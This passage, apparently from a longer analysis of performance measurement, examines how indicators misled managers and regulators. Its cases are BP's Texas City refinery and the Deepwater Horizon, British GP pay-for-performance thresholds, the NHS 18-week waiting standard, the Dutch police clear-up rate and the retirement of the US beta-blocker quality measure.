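| 2002 | A study ordered by the site's director rated personal safety performance as excellent. | The same study counted more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in 2000–2001 and found many inspections overdue. |
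| 2003 | Company auditors found personal and behavioural safety strong. | The same auditors found the infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. |
| 2004 | The injury rate reached its "best ever" level by July. | A fire in March cost $30 million. The year's leaks reached 607, up from 399 in 2002. |
| March 2005 | The refinery's leader praised the start to the year. | The site's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. |

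At a meeting in November 2004, managers showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work", along with photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. But they tended to treat every kind of danger as a problem of workers' behaviour. The actions they proposed at the meeting were mostly about following work rules, although many of the deaths had come from failures of process safety. A programme in which staff watched each other work produced 48,000 observations in 2004, but it did not usually cover equipment or management.

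Reports also tended to leave out bad news as they moved up the company. A 2004 summary for BP's chief executive reported real advances in safety across refining and marketing but did not mention three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City.

Before the explosion, flammable material had escaped from the unit's stack in eight serious incidents. Staff recorded five as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. The company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Nobody reported this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

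In late 2004 a consultancy called Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the workers closest to the valves. These workers thought their managers were too concerned with seat belts.

### Why falls are a poor guide to leaks

The Baker panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards come from causes such as corrosion, overpressure and failed alarms, and can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby. Handrails and gloves prevent the first kind of accident, while preventing the second kind depends on sound design and timely maintenance. A company can do well at one and neglect the other, but managers may have assumed that a site with few falls would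 also have few leaks.

Even when leaks injure people, they have little effect on the injury rate. Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 injuries a year, or one for every 100 workers, and that 17 come from falls, strains and similar accidents and one from a leak. Then maintenance gets worse, and leaks that injure people become three times as common. If nothing else changes, injuries rise to 20 a year, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Now suppose the refinery also runs a campaign about gloves and handrails that cuts the everyday injuries by a fifth. The yearly average becomes 13.6 everyday injuries and three from leaks, or 16.6 in all, so the injury rate falls by about 8% even though injuries from leaks have tripled.

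Disasters are too rare to correct the impression. If a well-run refinery averages one every 100 years and a badly run one averages one every 20 years, the good refinery has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one and the bad refinery has a 78% chance. Most badly run refineries would therefore have had no recent disaster. In August 2004, Texas City's process safety manager told plant managers that process safety was easy to ignore because its accidents were so infrequent. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident can make people complacent.

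The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates, although an earlier disaster had given it reason to know better. In 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report, OSHA observed that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and promised a system of priorities that would account for rare catastrophes. But OSHA kept concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that between 1995 and March 2005 federal inspectors made none of the comprehensive planned refinery inspections that OSHA's own directive called for. A shortage of trained inspectors was part of the reason.

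### The Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, an injury record gave the same kind of reassurance offshore. On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. BP was drilling the well with a rig owned by a contractor, Transocean. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept someone off work.

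The record was genuine, but it reflected how well the crew avoided injuries in daily work such as lifting and climbing. It had little bearing on whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold, or on how the crew would interpret a pressure test. Transocean continued to use such figures after the disaster. It told shareholders in 2011 that 2010 had been its best year for safety performance, citing injury statistics, and it based part of its executives' bonuses on that record. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the families of the dead.

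The Deepwater Horizon case is weaker evidence of misreading than Texas City. A BP vice-president described a decision against a check at the refinery because its injury record was good. The congratulations at Deepwater Horizon show what the visiting managers thought worth celebrating, but not that anyone decided against a check on the well for the same reason.

### Indicators for process safety

The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop standard lagging and leading indicators of process safety. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks. A leading indicator checks whether a safeguard is working, for instance by recording the share of equipment inspections that staff complete on time. The argument for leading indicators, as reported in ISHN's *CSB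 gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*, is that they reveal the condition of safety systems before anything escapes. Counting leaks is also useful, because often a leak would have been a catastrophe if something had ignited it.

API released the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, traces it to definitions that the chemical and petroleum industries had agreed in 2007. It arranges the indicators as a pyramid, which Keim set out in a presentation for API:

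- Tier 1 counts the more serious escapes of material.
- Tier 2 counts the less serious ones.
- Tiers 3 and 4 are indicators that each company defines for itself. Tier 4 covers matters such as operating discipline.

The definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 are the same for every company and are meant for public reporting nationwide.

According to Keim's slides, the labour members withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009. In October 2022, after API had published a third edition of the standard, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation as an "acceptable alternative action". The Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that the standard contained the indicators the Board had asked for, but that the committee had included no community leaders, regulators or environmental groups.

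It is less clear that the indicators predict accidents. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says a well-designed set will serve as a crystal ball. No study seems to show that refineries with worse scores later have more major accidents. There are good engineering reasons to expect this, since an untested relief valve is more likely to fail, but there were also good reasons to trust many measures that turned out to be poor predictors.

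It should be possible to test whether refineries' indicators predict fires by using data from the whole industry. In a joint investigation ten years after the explosion, *The Texas Tribune* and the *Houston Chronicle* reported that the Department of Energy had tracked nearly 350 refinery fires in eight years. The country has about 140 refineries, so each had roughly one fire every three years on average. A test at a single refinery would take decades, but an industry-wide test could take a few years. The journalists also counted at least 64 energy company workers and contractors killed in the decade before the explosion and at least 58 in the decade after it. The small decline is discouraging, although the counts aren't adjusted for the size of the workforce and the new standard existed for only about half of the second decade.

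Better indicators would not necessarily have prevented the explosion at Texas City, because the refinery already had some. It counted leaks, which rose by 52% in two years. It also tracked the share of tasks from process safety reviews that were finished on time, which fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The process safety manager noted that this share had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Restoring it might have raised the figure without making the refinery much safer, since Telos found that staff tended to tick off safety procedures without attending to the risk.

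Some in the industry still treated low injury rates as evidence of refinery safety after the explosion. In Safety and Health Magazine's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*, an industry representative answered criticism from the steelworkers' union by noting that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with five in manufacturing generally. Bill Hoyle, who had managed investigations for the Chemical Safety Board, replied that Texas City had also had a very low rate while its process safety programme and infrastructure were "in shambles".

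### Surrogation

Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for the habit of treating a measure as though it were the thing it stands for. Much of their research on it concerns companies that turn a strategy, such as pleasing customers, into numbers, such as customer survey scores. A manager who surrogates forgets about pleasing customers and thinks only about the score.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler ran laboratory experiments in which participants made decisions as managers of a company. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found that participants whose pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy were more inclined to treat that measure as the strategy than those whose pay depended on several measures. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that participants did this less if they had helped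 choose the strategy.

BP's arrangements resembled the conditions that encouraged surrogation. For two years the injury rate was the only safety measure in the Texas City bonus scheme, and group policy in London determined which safety figures the refinery had to report. The experiments therefore plausibly explain how capable managers could come to equate safety with a rate of falls and strains. They cannot show how strong the effect would be in experienced refinery managers, who had seen fires and knew people who had died in them.

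The 2012 result seems to support using several measures, which conflicts with Smith's advice to rely on few indicators to avoid misinterpretation. The Texas City case suggests that the number of measures matters less than what they cover. Managers' performance contracts there had four safety measures, but all four concerned harm to individuals, so a manager who met all of them would still have learned almost nothing about corroded pipes.

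Surrogation is also hard to distinguish from self-interest. A manager paid on the injury rate has a good reason to pursue it, even if he knows it is not the same as safety. The Telos consultants reported something like this at Texas City, where managers gave more attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them during their current posting. They could put off spending on equipment more easily, since any consequences might come under a later manager. The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the explosion, so each could reasonably expect a short stay.

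### Misreading or cost-cutting

Perhaps nobody misread anything, and BP simply did not want to pay for repairs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's first organisational finding was that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure had impaired process safety. Total maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After the 1999 merger, BP sought to cut the refinery's fixed costs by 25%. In 2002 its engineers proposed connecting a flare to the drum that later overflowed, but the company chose a cheaper option.

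Events in the months before the explosion strengthen this argument. In late 2004, a year in which the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit, executives asked for another 25% budget cut. The refinery's leader objected and got less than half of the money restored. In February 2005 two senior executives attended a presentation in Houston that covered the Telos findings, the three deaths in 2004, the unfinished process safety tasks and a grade of "D" for the availability of the refinery's equipment. These executives could not have believed that the injury rate was the only evidence available.

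The vice-president's explanation, that executives held back because injury rates had improved, calls for some caution. He gave it after the explosion, when misunderstanding a number was a more comfortable account than declining to spend money. The Baker panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs, but it found that BP had not always provided enough.

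Cost pressure probably explains the plant's bad condition better than the misread injury rate does. The pipes and gauges had been deteriorating since before BP owned them, and managers could have cut the maintenance budget without misreading the injury rate. The misreading helps explain why the warnings did not stop the cuts. An executive who had both a report of corroded pipes and a record-low injury rate could tell himself that Texas City was improving, and he had a financial reason to prefer that conclusion. Without the injury rate to cite, he would have had to justify the cuts despite the warnings.

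OSHA offers a partial check on this argument. It was short of inspectors, but it did not benefit from BP's savings. It still directed inspections towards workplaces with high injury rates, so a refinery with a low rate attracted less attention. This suggests that people can take injury rates as a guide to major hazards without a financial interest in doing so.

### Texas City under the fixed-behaviour test

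The executives' error passes the fixed-behaviour test. Even if nobody at Texas City had reacted to the injury rate, it would have contained very little information about the tower because it counted mostly falls and strains. Anyone in London who relied on it would still have been wrong about the risk of an explosion.

Other parts of the failure came from people's reactions to the measures. Refinery managers put their effort into what the company counted and rewarded, which Smith calls tunnel vision. The site's 2005 safety plan also recorded that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences, so the injury rate may have been too low. Without these reactions, the rate would probably have been higher and the executives might have intervened, but they would have been acting on a number that still had little to do with explosions.

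OSHA's mistake more clearly qualifies as a failure caused by the measurer, because it did not depend on anything BP did to its figures. After the Phillips explosion, OSHA itself reported that petrochemical plants already had fewer ordinary accidents than the rest of manufacturing. Using injury rates to look for danger would therefore have sent inspectors elsewhere even if no refinery had ever tried to improve its rate.

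## Payment targets in British general practice

The indicators in British general practice counted such things as how many diabetic patients had their cholesterol under control. They were much closer to their goal than the number that reassured BP's executives, which had little to do with explosions. The problem was the target levels, which many practices reached almost at once. Improvement levelled off after about three years, and the payers left most of the levels unchanged until 2011.

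General practitioners (GPs) are the family doctors of the NHS. In 2004 the government introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid their practices for meeting targets, on top of a payment for each registered patient. Guthrie and Tang (2016), in *What did we learn from 12 years of the Quality and Outcomes Framework?*, describe its "core bargain" as better care for patients in return for higher pay for GPs. The government also hoped that higher pay would restore morale, which had fallen so low that practices had trouble recruiting and keeping doctors.

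### How the framework paid for care

*Setting performance targets in pay for performance programmes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2014) describes how practices earned points. Each indicator carried a number of points and had a lower and an upper threshold for the share of patients receiving the right care, known as the practice's achievement. A practice earned no points until its achievement passed the lower threshold, and it earned all of them at the upper threshold. Between the two, its points rose in a straight line, so the share of points earned was (a − L) / (U − L), where a is the practice's achievement, L the lower threshold and U the upper one.

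One of the original indicators was the share of patients with coronary heart disease who were taking beta blockers, drugs that reduce the strain on the heart. Its lower threshold was 25% and its upper threshold 50%. If the indicator is worth ten points, practices earn the following:

| Patients taking beta blockers | Points earned |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 70% | 10 |
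| 90% | 10 |

Up to 50%, each extra percentage point of achievement earns 0.4 points. A point was worth £133.76 just before the payers raised the rate in 2013, so a practice with 100 heart patients would get about £53 for each additional patient it treated up to the fiftieth, and nothing for any after that. The actual payment also depended on the practice's size and how common the disease was among its patients.

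Exception reporting allowed practices to leave some patients out of the calculation, for example because they refused the treatment or could not safely take the drug. This meant doctors did not have to press unsuitable treatment on people, but a practice could also raise its percentage without treating anyone else.

### Targets below existing performance

The Department of Health negotiated the framework with the British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors. According to Doran and colleagues, the negotiators had no robust evidence of how well practices were already performing. They set every lower threshold at 25% and the upper thresholds between 50% and 90%, depending on how difficult they thought each indicator would be.

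Roland (2016) reports in the *BMJ* that the payment framework cost nearly £300 million more than expected in its first year because the government had underestimated the existing quality of care. Many practices scored close to the maximum that year and were paid accordingly.

The government could have known that care was getting better. A study by Calvert, listed in a table published with Gillam's review of the research, followed diabetic patients in 147 practices from 2002 to 2007. Their care had been improving every year before the framework began. A target for 2004 based on an impression of practices a few years earlier would therefore have been too low.

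The overpayment was partly intended, because raising GPs' incomes was part of the bargain. But the government had not planned to raise them this much, and Roland notes that it recovered the increase by keeping pay rises at or near zero for the next ten years. Li and Evans call this problem "overcompensation" in their typology, meaning incentive payments higher than needed to meet the targets. They list complacency separately, but here the same low thresholds caused both.

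In 2006 the negotiators raised most of the lower thresholds to 40%. They also raised the upper threshold for 12 of the 50 clinical indicators, by 5 to 20 percentage points, and lowered it for one. They made no further changes until 2011, although by then average achievement exceeded the upper threshold on 66 of 71 clinical indicators.

### Improvement before and after 2004

The best-known evidence of a slowdown comes from Stephen Campbell and colleagues, whose work Gillam's table also lists. They collected their own data on the care of asthma, diabetes and coronary heart disease in 42 English practices, twice before the framework began (1998 and 2003) and twice after (2005 and 2007). This design, called an interrupted time series, compares the trend after a change with the trend before it.

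Care for asthma, diabetes and heart disease was already improving between 1998 and 2003. From 2003 to 2005, improvement sped up for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease. By 2007, after practices had reached the targets, improvement had slowed for all three conditions, and aspects of care that earned no payment had got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease.

In their review, Guthrie and Tang associate the Quality and Outcomes Framework with better performance on the rewarded indicators in its first two to four years. Doran and colleagues found little improvement after the third year in the share of diabetic patients whose cholesterol met the target. Calvert's study found that improvements in diabetic patients' blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure slowed after the framework was introduced.

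These studies cannot show how care would have changed without the framework, because every practice in the country could join at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Campbell's team also had only two measurements from before 2004, too few to show whether improvement was already slowing by 2003, as it might have been if practices had begun with the easiest changes.

### Why improvement slowed

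Doctors may have eased off because further work earned them nothing. The payers may have taken the met targets as proof that care was good and stopped asking for more. Or care may have come close to the best that practices could realistically provide. Any of these would produce fast improvement followed by a plateau. The most useful evidence comes from the few occasions when the payers changed a payment threshold, because this altered what practices earned without changing their patients.

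In a Harvard dissertation, Richardson found that practices responded to the specific incentives around each payment threshold. The clearest case is the beta blocker indicator, whose upper threshold, above which payment stopped rising, was raised from 50% to 60% in 2006. In the year before the change, 1,748 practices, about a fifth of the total, reported between 50% and 60% and so earned full payment. Their average rose by only 0.3 percentage points that year, but by 11.1 points, to 66.8%, in the year after the change.

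Most of this rise came from exception reporting. Suppose a practice with 100 heart patients excludes 16 of them and gives beta blockers to 47 of the remaining 84, so its achievement is 56%. The next year it excludes 26 patients and treats 49 of the remaining 74, which raises its achievement to 66%. These figures are close to the real averages. Exclusions rose from 15.8% to 25.8% of patients, and prescribing rose by 1.9 percentage points. The practices had apparently not raised their achievement earlier because nobody paid them to, but their patients seem to have missed little treatment because of the low threshold.

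Influenza vaccination provided a better-controlled test. In 2006 the upper threshold for patients with heart disease rose from 85% to 90%, while the thresholds for patients with diabetes, stroke and chronic lung disease did not change. Relative to the other groups, vaccination of heart patients rose by 0.41 percentage points and exclusions by 0.26. The response was larger in practices that had started with lower vaccination rates. The higher threshold led to some extra care, but not much for a five-point increase.

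In *The Tougher the Better*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2012) examined how Scottish GPs' performance changed when the upper thresholds rose. In the journal version (2015), the average gain was 1.77%. Low-performing GPs improved by 13.22% and high-performing GPs by 0.24%. The high performers might have improved so little because they had reached a natural limit, or because many of them were already above the new thresholds and so had no financial reason to change.

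The average practice exceeded nearly all the upper thresholds by more than pay alone would explain. Professional pride is one possible reason, since most doctors presumably don't stop treating diabetes when more treatment earns no more money. Oxholm, Kristensen and Sutton (2018), in *Uncertainty about the effort-performance relationship in threshold-based payment schemes*, found that GPs who are unsure how their efforts will affect their measured results also do some unpaid work beyond the threshold, apparently as insurance against falling short. This might also explain part of the slowdown, because practices that learn how the scheme works need less insurance.

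The best-performing practices probably plateaued because they had little room left to improve. Doran and colleagues note that on several indicators the top quarter of practices were at or near 100%. This limit does not explain why weaker practices stopped improving while others were well ahead of them. It also cannot explain why care that earned no payments got worse in Campbell's study, since care that has reached its limit stays level. The decline suggests that staff moved their attention to the conditions and tests that earned payments, which Smith calls tunnel vision.

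The evidence that payers confused a met target with good care is weaker. Doran and colleagues give three reasons for the years of inaction:

- Nobody had clearly defined what the thresholds were for. The upper ones were supposed to represent the maximum "practically achievable", but it was unclear whether they should maintain performance or improve it.
- Any change needed the agreement of the BMA, which resisted higher thresholds to protect practices' incomes.
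- The annual review concentrated on the clinical evidence for each treatment and paid little attention to how incentives affected doctors.

Only the unclear purpose comes close to complacency, because a payer that has not decided whether 70% is a minimum or an ambition has no particular reason to act when practices reach 80%. The BMA's resistance is a matter of bargaining power, and officials can lose a negotiation while knowing that a target is too low. Researchers working for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which had taken over the annual review, recommended setting each upper threshold at the 75th percentile of earlier results, the level that a quarter of practices had exceeded. The negotiators rejected this in 2010 and raised the thresholds of two indicators by one percentage point. Four of the five people who wrote the 2014 article had held contracts with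 NICE for this kind of work, so they are not neutral about the rejection.

The plateau seems to have occurred partly because the strongest practices had reached a real limit and partly because a weaker minority lacked an incentive to improve, a problem the payers allowed to continue. Ending payment for an indicator altogether, as the payers later did with several, is a clearer test of whether doctors work only for the payment.

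### Who relaxed

Complacency only partly passes the fixed-behaviour test. Suppose GPs had treated patients and recorded their care exactly as they would have without the framework. Many practices were already above the upper thresholds, so the government would still have paid them close to the maximum. It could also have credited the framework for their scores, although the framework would have changed nothing. This error is the measurer's and does not depend on any reaction from doctors.

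The slowdown in improvement would disappear if behaviour were fixed, to the extent that practices stopped improving because the payment stopped. If care had instead reached its natural limit, the doctors had not failed, and the only fault was that the payers kept offering money for improvements that were no longer possible.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) attribute the crowding of results around a target to the party being measured. They call this "threshold effects" and class it as a form of gaming. A target puts pressure on those below it to improve, but it also gives those above it a perverse incentive to let their performance slip back to the standard.

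A hospital that slips back in this way may be run by someone like Goddard and Smith's coasting manager, or by leaders who honestly think that meeting the target is good enough. Only the first is gaming, but the figures would look the same in both cases.

Crowding at the thresholds was limited in general practice because average achievement was well above most of them, but some indicators do show it. Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, cite research that found a cluster of practices at the threshold of the framework's indicator for measuring blood pressure. Their own study found a much more striking example in hospitals.

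### The 18-week hospital waiting standard

Since 2012, English hospital trusts have been expected to ensure that at least 92% of the patients on their waiting lists have waited less than 18 weeks since referral. A trust with 10,000 people on its list can therefore meet the standard with up to 800 who have waited longer. Until 2017, a trust that missed the standard could be fined up to 2.5% of its income from healthcare.

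Quinn and colleagues tested whether the number of trusts at each performance level jumped at the 92% standard. If trusts ignored the standard, the number would change smoothly from one level to the next. In monthly data from about 130 general hospital trusts between January 2016 and September 2021, they found strong evidence of a jump in every financial year up to 2019/20, with far more trusts just meeting the standard than just missing it.

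There was no clear evidence of a jump in the two pandemic years, when almost no trust could get near 92%. The test results for those years were fairly close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so a small effect may have remained.

The jump continued after the fines ended, so hospitals were evidently aiming for the target even without a financial penalty. It appeared in fewer types of treatment from 2017/18 onwards but persisted overall for three more years, while regulators continued to put pressure on trusts that missed the standard.

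The jump shows that trusts aimed at the target, but not which way they moved to reach it. Some may have worked their way up to 92% and others slipped down. Edwards and Black, in *Targets*, an editorial published with the study, say that hospitals doing better than the target may let their performance fall back to it. The yearly figures are compatible with this but do not prove it:

| Financial year | A quarter of trusts at or below | Median trust | A quarter of trusts at or above |
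|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 2016/17 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| 2017/18 | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| 2018/19 | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| 2019/20 | 81% | 85% | 91% |
| 2020/21 | 64% was the median; a quarter were at or below 56% | 64% | 71% |

Before the pandemic, performance at the better trusts fell gradually from 94% to just below the 92% target. If these trusts had simply relaxed, the weaker ones should have been catching up, but they were falling much faster. Growing pressure on hospitals more likely explains most of the decline. The target may even have helped, by giving trusts close to 92% a reason to maintain their performance.

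The worse effect is on which patients a hospital treats first. A patient who has waited 50 weeks counts the same as one who has waited 19, so the standard gives hospitals no reason to treat the first patient sooner. If a hospital treats an urgent patient in the third week instead of a less urgent one who is about to reach the eighteenth, the number of long waiters rises by one. A hospital at exactly 92% would therefore miss the standard by making the right medical decision. Quinn and colleagues interpret the jump as a sign that the target may have taken priority over clinical need, although they did not examine individual patients' records.

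### The case for fixed targets

Fixed targets can help most where performance is worst. In the framework, the practices that started lowest improved fastest. They all had something to gain from each additional patient, whereas a scheme that rewards only the best practices gives those at the bottom little chance of a reward. Doran and colleagues also point out that practices know in advance what they have to achieve and that all of them can succeed, so none loses money over a trivial difference in rank.

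The strongest evidence comes from the English target regime of the early 2000s. From 1996, ambulance trusts were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Bevan and Hood report that after the government made the target count towards the published star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost no patient in England was reported as waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the lists were reported as waiting that long.

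These gains are probably smaller than they look. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real. But changing response times of eight and a half minutes cannot account for a rise from 40% to nearly 70%, so much of the improvement in the worst-performing trusts must have been real unless the falsification was far more extensive than inspectors found.

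A target also allows people to stop once they have met it. Li and Evans's typology includes "toxic ambition", which is constant pressure to improve even when performance meets or exceeds the target. A practice that has treated every diabetic patient who is likely to benefit should probably spend its next hour on something else. Pressing it to improve further may lead to overtreatment, or to more exclusions, as with the beta blockers. Imperial College London's *Setting more ambitious targets for general practices may not improve quality of care* summarises research in which tougher local schemes got practices to meet more targets, though, as the title suggests, the researchers were unsure how much patients gained.

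If a threshold is meant as a minimum, a plateau above it is not a failure, and the payer should look at how many practices remain below it. If it is meant to keep performance rising, the payer has to move it, and choosing how is difficult. Bevan and Hood warn that basing next year's target on last year's performance encourages managers to hold back, while a single target for everyone encourages crowding around that target.

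The percentile method that the NICE researchers proposed avoids most of this problem because it bases targets on the past performance of all practices together. Caley, Burn and colleagues, who studied the likely effects of such a change, had data on 8,123 practices in England. Among that many, a single practice has no reason to hold back, because the 75th percentile would fall noticeably only if many practices held back together.

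In 2012 the Department of Health decided to impose a version of the method that would raise the upper thresholds by an average of 14.7 percentage points. It also set each lower threshold 40 percentage points below the upper one, which weakened the change considerably. On the indicator for diabetic patients' cholesterol, the 75th percentile was 85.1%, so the lower threshold would be 45.1%. The median practice, at 81.3%, would earn (81.3 − 45.1) / 40, or about 90% of the points, without improving. The new thresholds applied to 20 indicators in 2013, and the BMA then had the rest postponed by a year.

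Edwards and Black think that the way managers use a target matters more than its level. Their example is CompStat, the system the New York Police Department used to try to cut serious crime in the 1990s. Its designer, Jack Maple, held local commanders to account for reducing crime, but he was more likely to fire one for failing to understand local crime patterns than for missing a headline figure. A commander who had met the target still had to explain what was happening in the precinct. After Maple's time, commanders had to show more activity instead, so that the mayor could announce how much more the police were doing, and commanders learned to manipulate the counts.

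## Measures that no longer separate good from bad performance

An indicator can stop distinguishing good work from bad because nearly everyone scores 98%, or because the work has changed so much that a falling figure no longer means worse performance. A payer can raise a threshold that turns out to be too low, as the British payers eventually did, but a higher target doesn't help with an indicator like this. The measurer has to replace the indicator or drop it. Some measurers do neither, which is one of the two failures called ossification.

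### Two meanings of ossification

Smith uses "ossification" to mean the paralysis of an organisation, and van Thiel and Leeuw describe how it can happen. Staff learn which parts of their work matter to the body that monitors them and concentrate on those. Eventually all their effort goes into satisfying the monitor, and they care more about appearing efficient than about being efficient.

In the later sense, ossification means that the measurement scheme stops changing. A hospital can keep changing while its regulator still measures what mattered ten years ago.

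Outdated measures and the paralysis Smith had in mind often occur together. Hospitals that avoid outpatient techniques to protect their day-case rate are an example, since they would have no reason to avoid them if the measurer updated the indicator. But either problem can occur alone. A new and sensible scheme can make managers timid if their jobs depend on it, and an outdated scheme has little effect on staff who ignore it.

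### The performance paradox

In 1994 the organisational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta gave the name "performance paradox" to the weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. As van Thiel and Leeuw summarise their argument, indicators tend to run down over time and lose the ability to tell good performers from bad. Four processes cause this:

- Positive learning: people get better at the work until almost everyone does it well.
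- Perverse learning: people find out what the scheme counts and use that knowledge to manipulate their results.
- Selection: better performers replace poor ones, so those who remain score much the same.
- Suppression: people ignore differences in performance.

Of the ways a measure can stop separating good from bad performance, only perverse learning requires gaming. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite Smith's example of the NHS, which agreed that nobody should wait more than two years for an operation. The clock started at the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed the consultation. The reported wait fell, but patients waited as long as before.

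Positive learning and selection benefit the people who use a service, but they leave less difference between performers for an indicator to detect, even though it may describe each one as accurately as ever. For example, two health plans might each have 100 patients who have had a heart attack. If one plan's doctors prescribe the right drug 55% of the time and the other's 75% of the time, the better plan will report the higher figure in more than 99 years out of 100. If the true rates are 97% and 98%, the better plan will report the higher figure only about 59% of the time. The worse plan will do so about a quarter of the time, and they will tie in the remaining years, so a choice between them based on this measure would depend mostly on chance.

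Suppression is harder to classify. A measurer can ignore differences in performance out of politeness or inertia, without any help from the people measured. But van Thiel and Leeuw also link suppression to organisations that care only about appearing efficient, which is closer to gaming.

### The Dutch clear-up rate

The clear-up rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve, is a common measure of police performance in many countries. In the Netherlands it was falling in the 1990s, so the police appeared to be getting worse. Yet over the same period they were arresting more offenders, and the courts were punishing more of them. Wiebrens and Essers (1999), as reported by van Thiel and Leeuw, attributed this contradiction to changes in crime. Crime had become more violent, but the rate gave serious and minor offences the same weight. The police were also arresting more people who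 had committed a crime together, as vandals often do, so each arrest accounted for fewer solved crimes.

Group offending can make the clear-up rate fall while arrests rise. Suppose that in one year the police record 1,000 crimes and solve 250, each committed by one person, so they make 250 arrests. Some years later they again record 1,000 crimes but solve 220, with an average of 1.5 offenders each, and make 330 arrests. The clear-up rate has fallen from 25% to 22%, while arrests have risen by 32%. A minister who sees only the rate may conclude that detectives are working less hard, although they have processed more suspects.

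Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the problem was the indicator rather than the police, and that it needed replacing. The crimes had changed, so the same percentage no longer meant the same thing. None of Meyer and Gupta's four processes quite covers this case. Police forces had not all become equally good, and nobody had manipulated the figures. The case easily passes the fixed-behaviour test, since the rate would have misled readers even if no police officer had heard of it.

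The case against the clear-up rate is less complete than the conclusion suggests. Van Thiel and Leeuw do not explain why more violence should lower the rate. Violent cases may take more of a detective's time, but their victims can often identify the attacker, which should make them easier to solve. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of police work. If recorded crime grows faster than arrests, the police may be working harder while a burglary victim's chance of seeing the burglar caught falls. The clear-up rate describes that chance correctly, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of police performance.

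Van Thiel and Leeuw suggest that an indicator that understates performance can do harm, because measurers use such figures to impose sanctions. If a police force lost money over its clear-up rate, it would be penalized for a change in how people commit crimes.

### Beta blockers after a heart attack

American health insurers provide an example of a measure that its owner did retire. The National Quality Forum, a body that endorses health care measures, describes a randomised trial of beta blockers for people who had just had a heart attack. The researchers ended the trial nine months early because the benefit was so clear. Of the patients who took the drugs, 7.2% died, compared with 9.8% of those who did not, so the drugs prevented about one death for every 38 patients treated. Even so, many doctors did not prescribe them.

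In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which evaluates American health plans, began reporting the share of each plan's heart attack patients who received a beta blocker prescription within seven days of leaving hospital. About two-thirds of American survivors were getting the drugs then, according to MDedge, a medical news service. By 2006 the figure was 98% in private plans, 94% in Medicare plans (federal insurance mainly for older people) and 88% in Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes).

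NCQA retired the measure on 8 May 2007, after its committee on performance measurement voted unanimously to do so. The physician Thomas Lee, who co-chaired the committee, wrote in an article entitled "Eulogy for a Quality Measure" that the measure was "simply no longer needed". Running Hospital's blog post *Three for the Road* (2007) reproduces the opening of the article.

Retiring the measure is easy to defend for private plans. Every plan was close to 98%, so the ranking had become mostly chance, and collecting the figures still took time. In Medicaid plans, 12 in every 100 patients were still missing the treatment, six times the rate in private plans. If the trial's result applied to these patients, the missed treatment would lead to about three more deaths per 1,000 Medicaid patients and about one more per 2,000 privately insured patients. NCQA could have retired the measure for private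 plans and kept it for Medicaid.

Other measurers took longer to act on the same success. The National Quality Forum first endorsed a hospital version of the measure, which counted prescriptions at discharge, in 2007, the year NCQA dropped its own. In 2012 it moved the hospital version to "reserve status", a category for measures that almost everybody now meets. Medicare's hospital reporting programme kept its version, AMI-5, until a rule published in August 2014. That rule removed 19 measures that hospital staff had to compile from patients' charts, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*.

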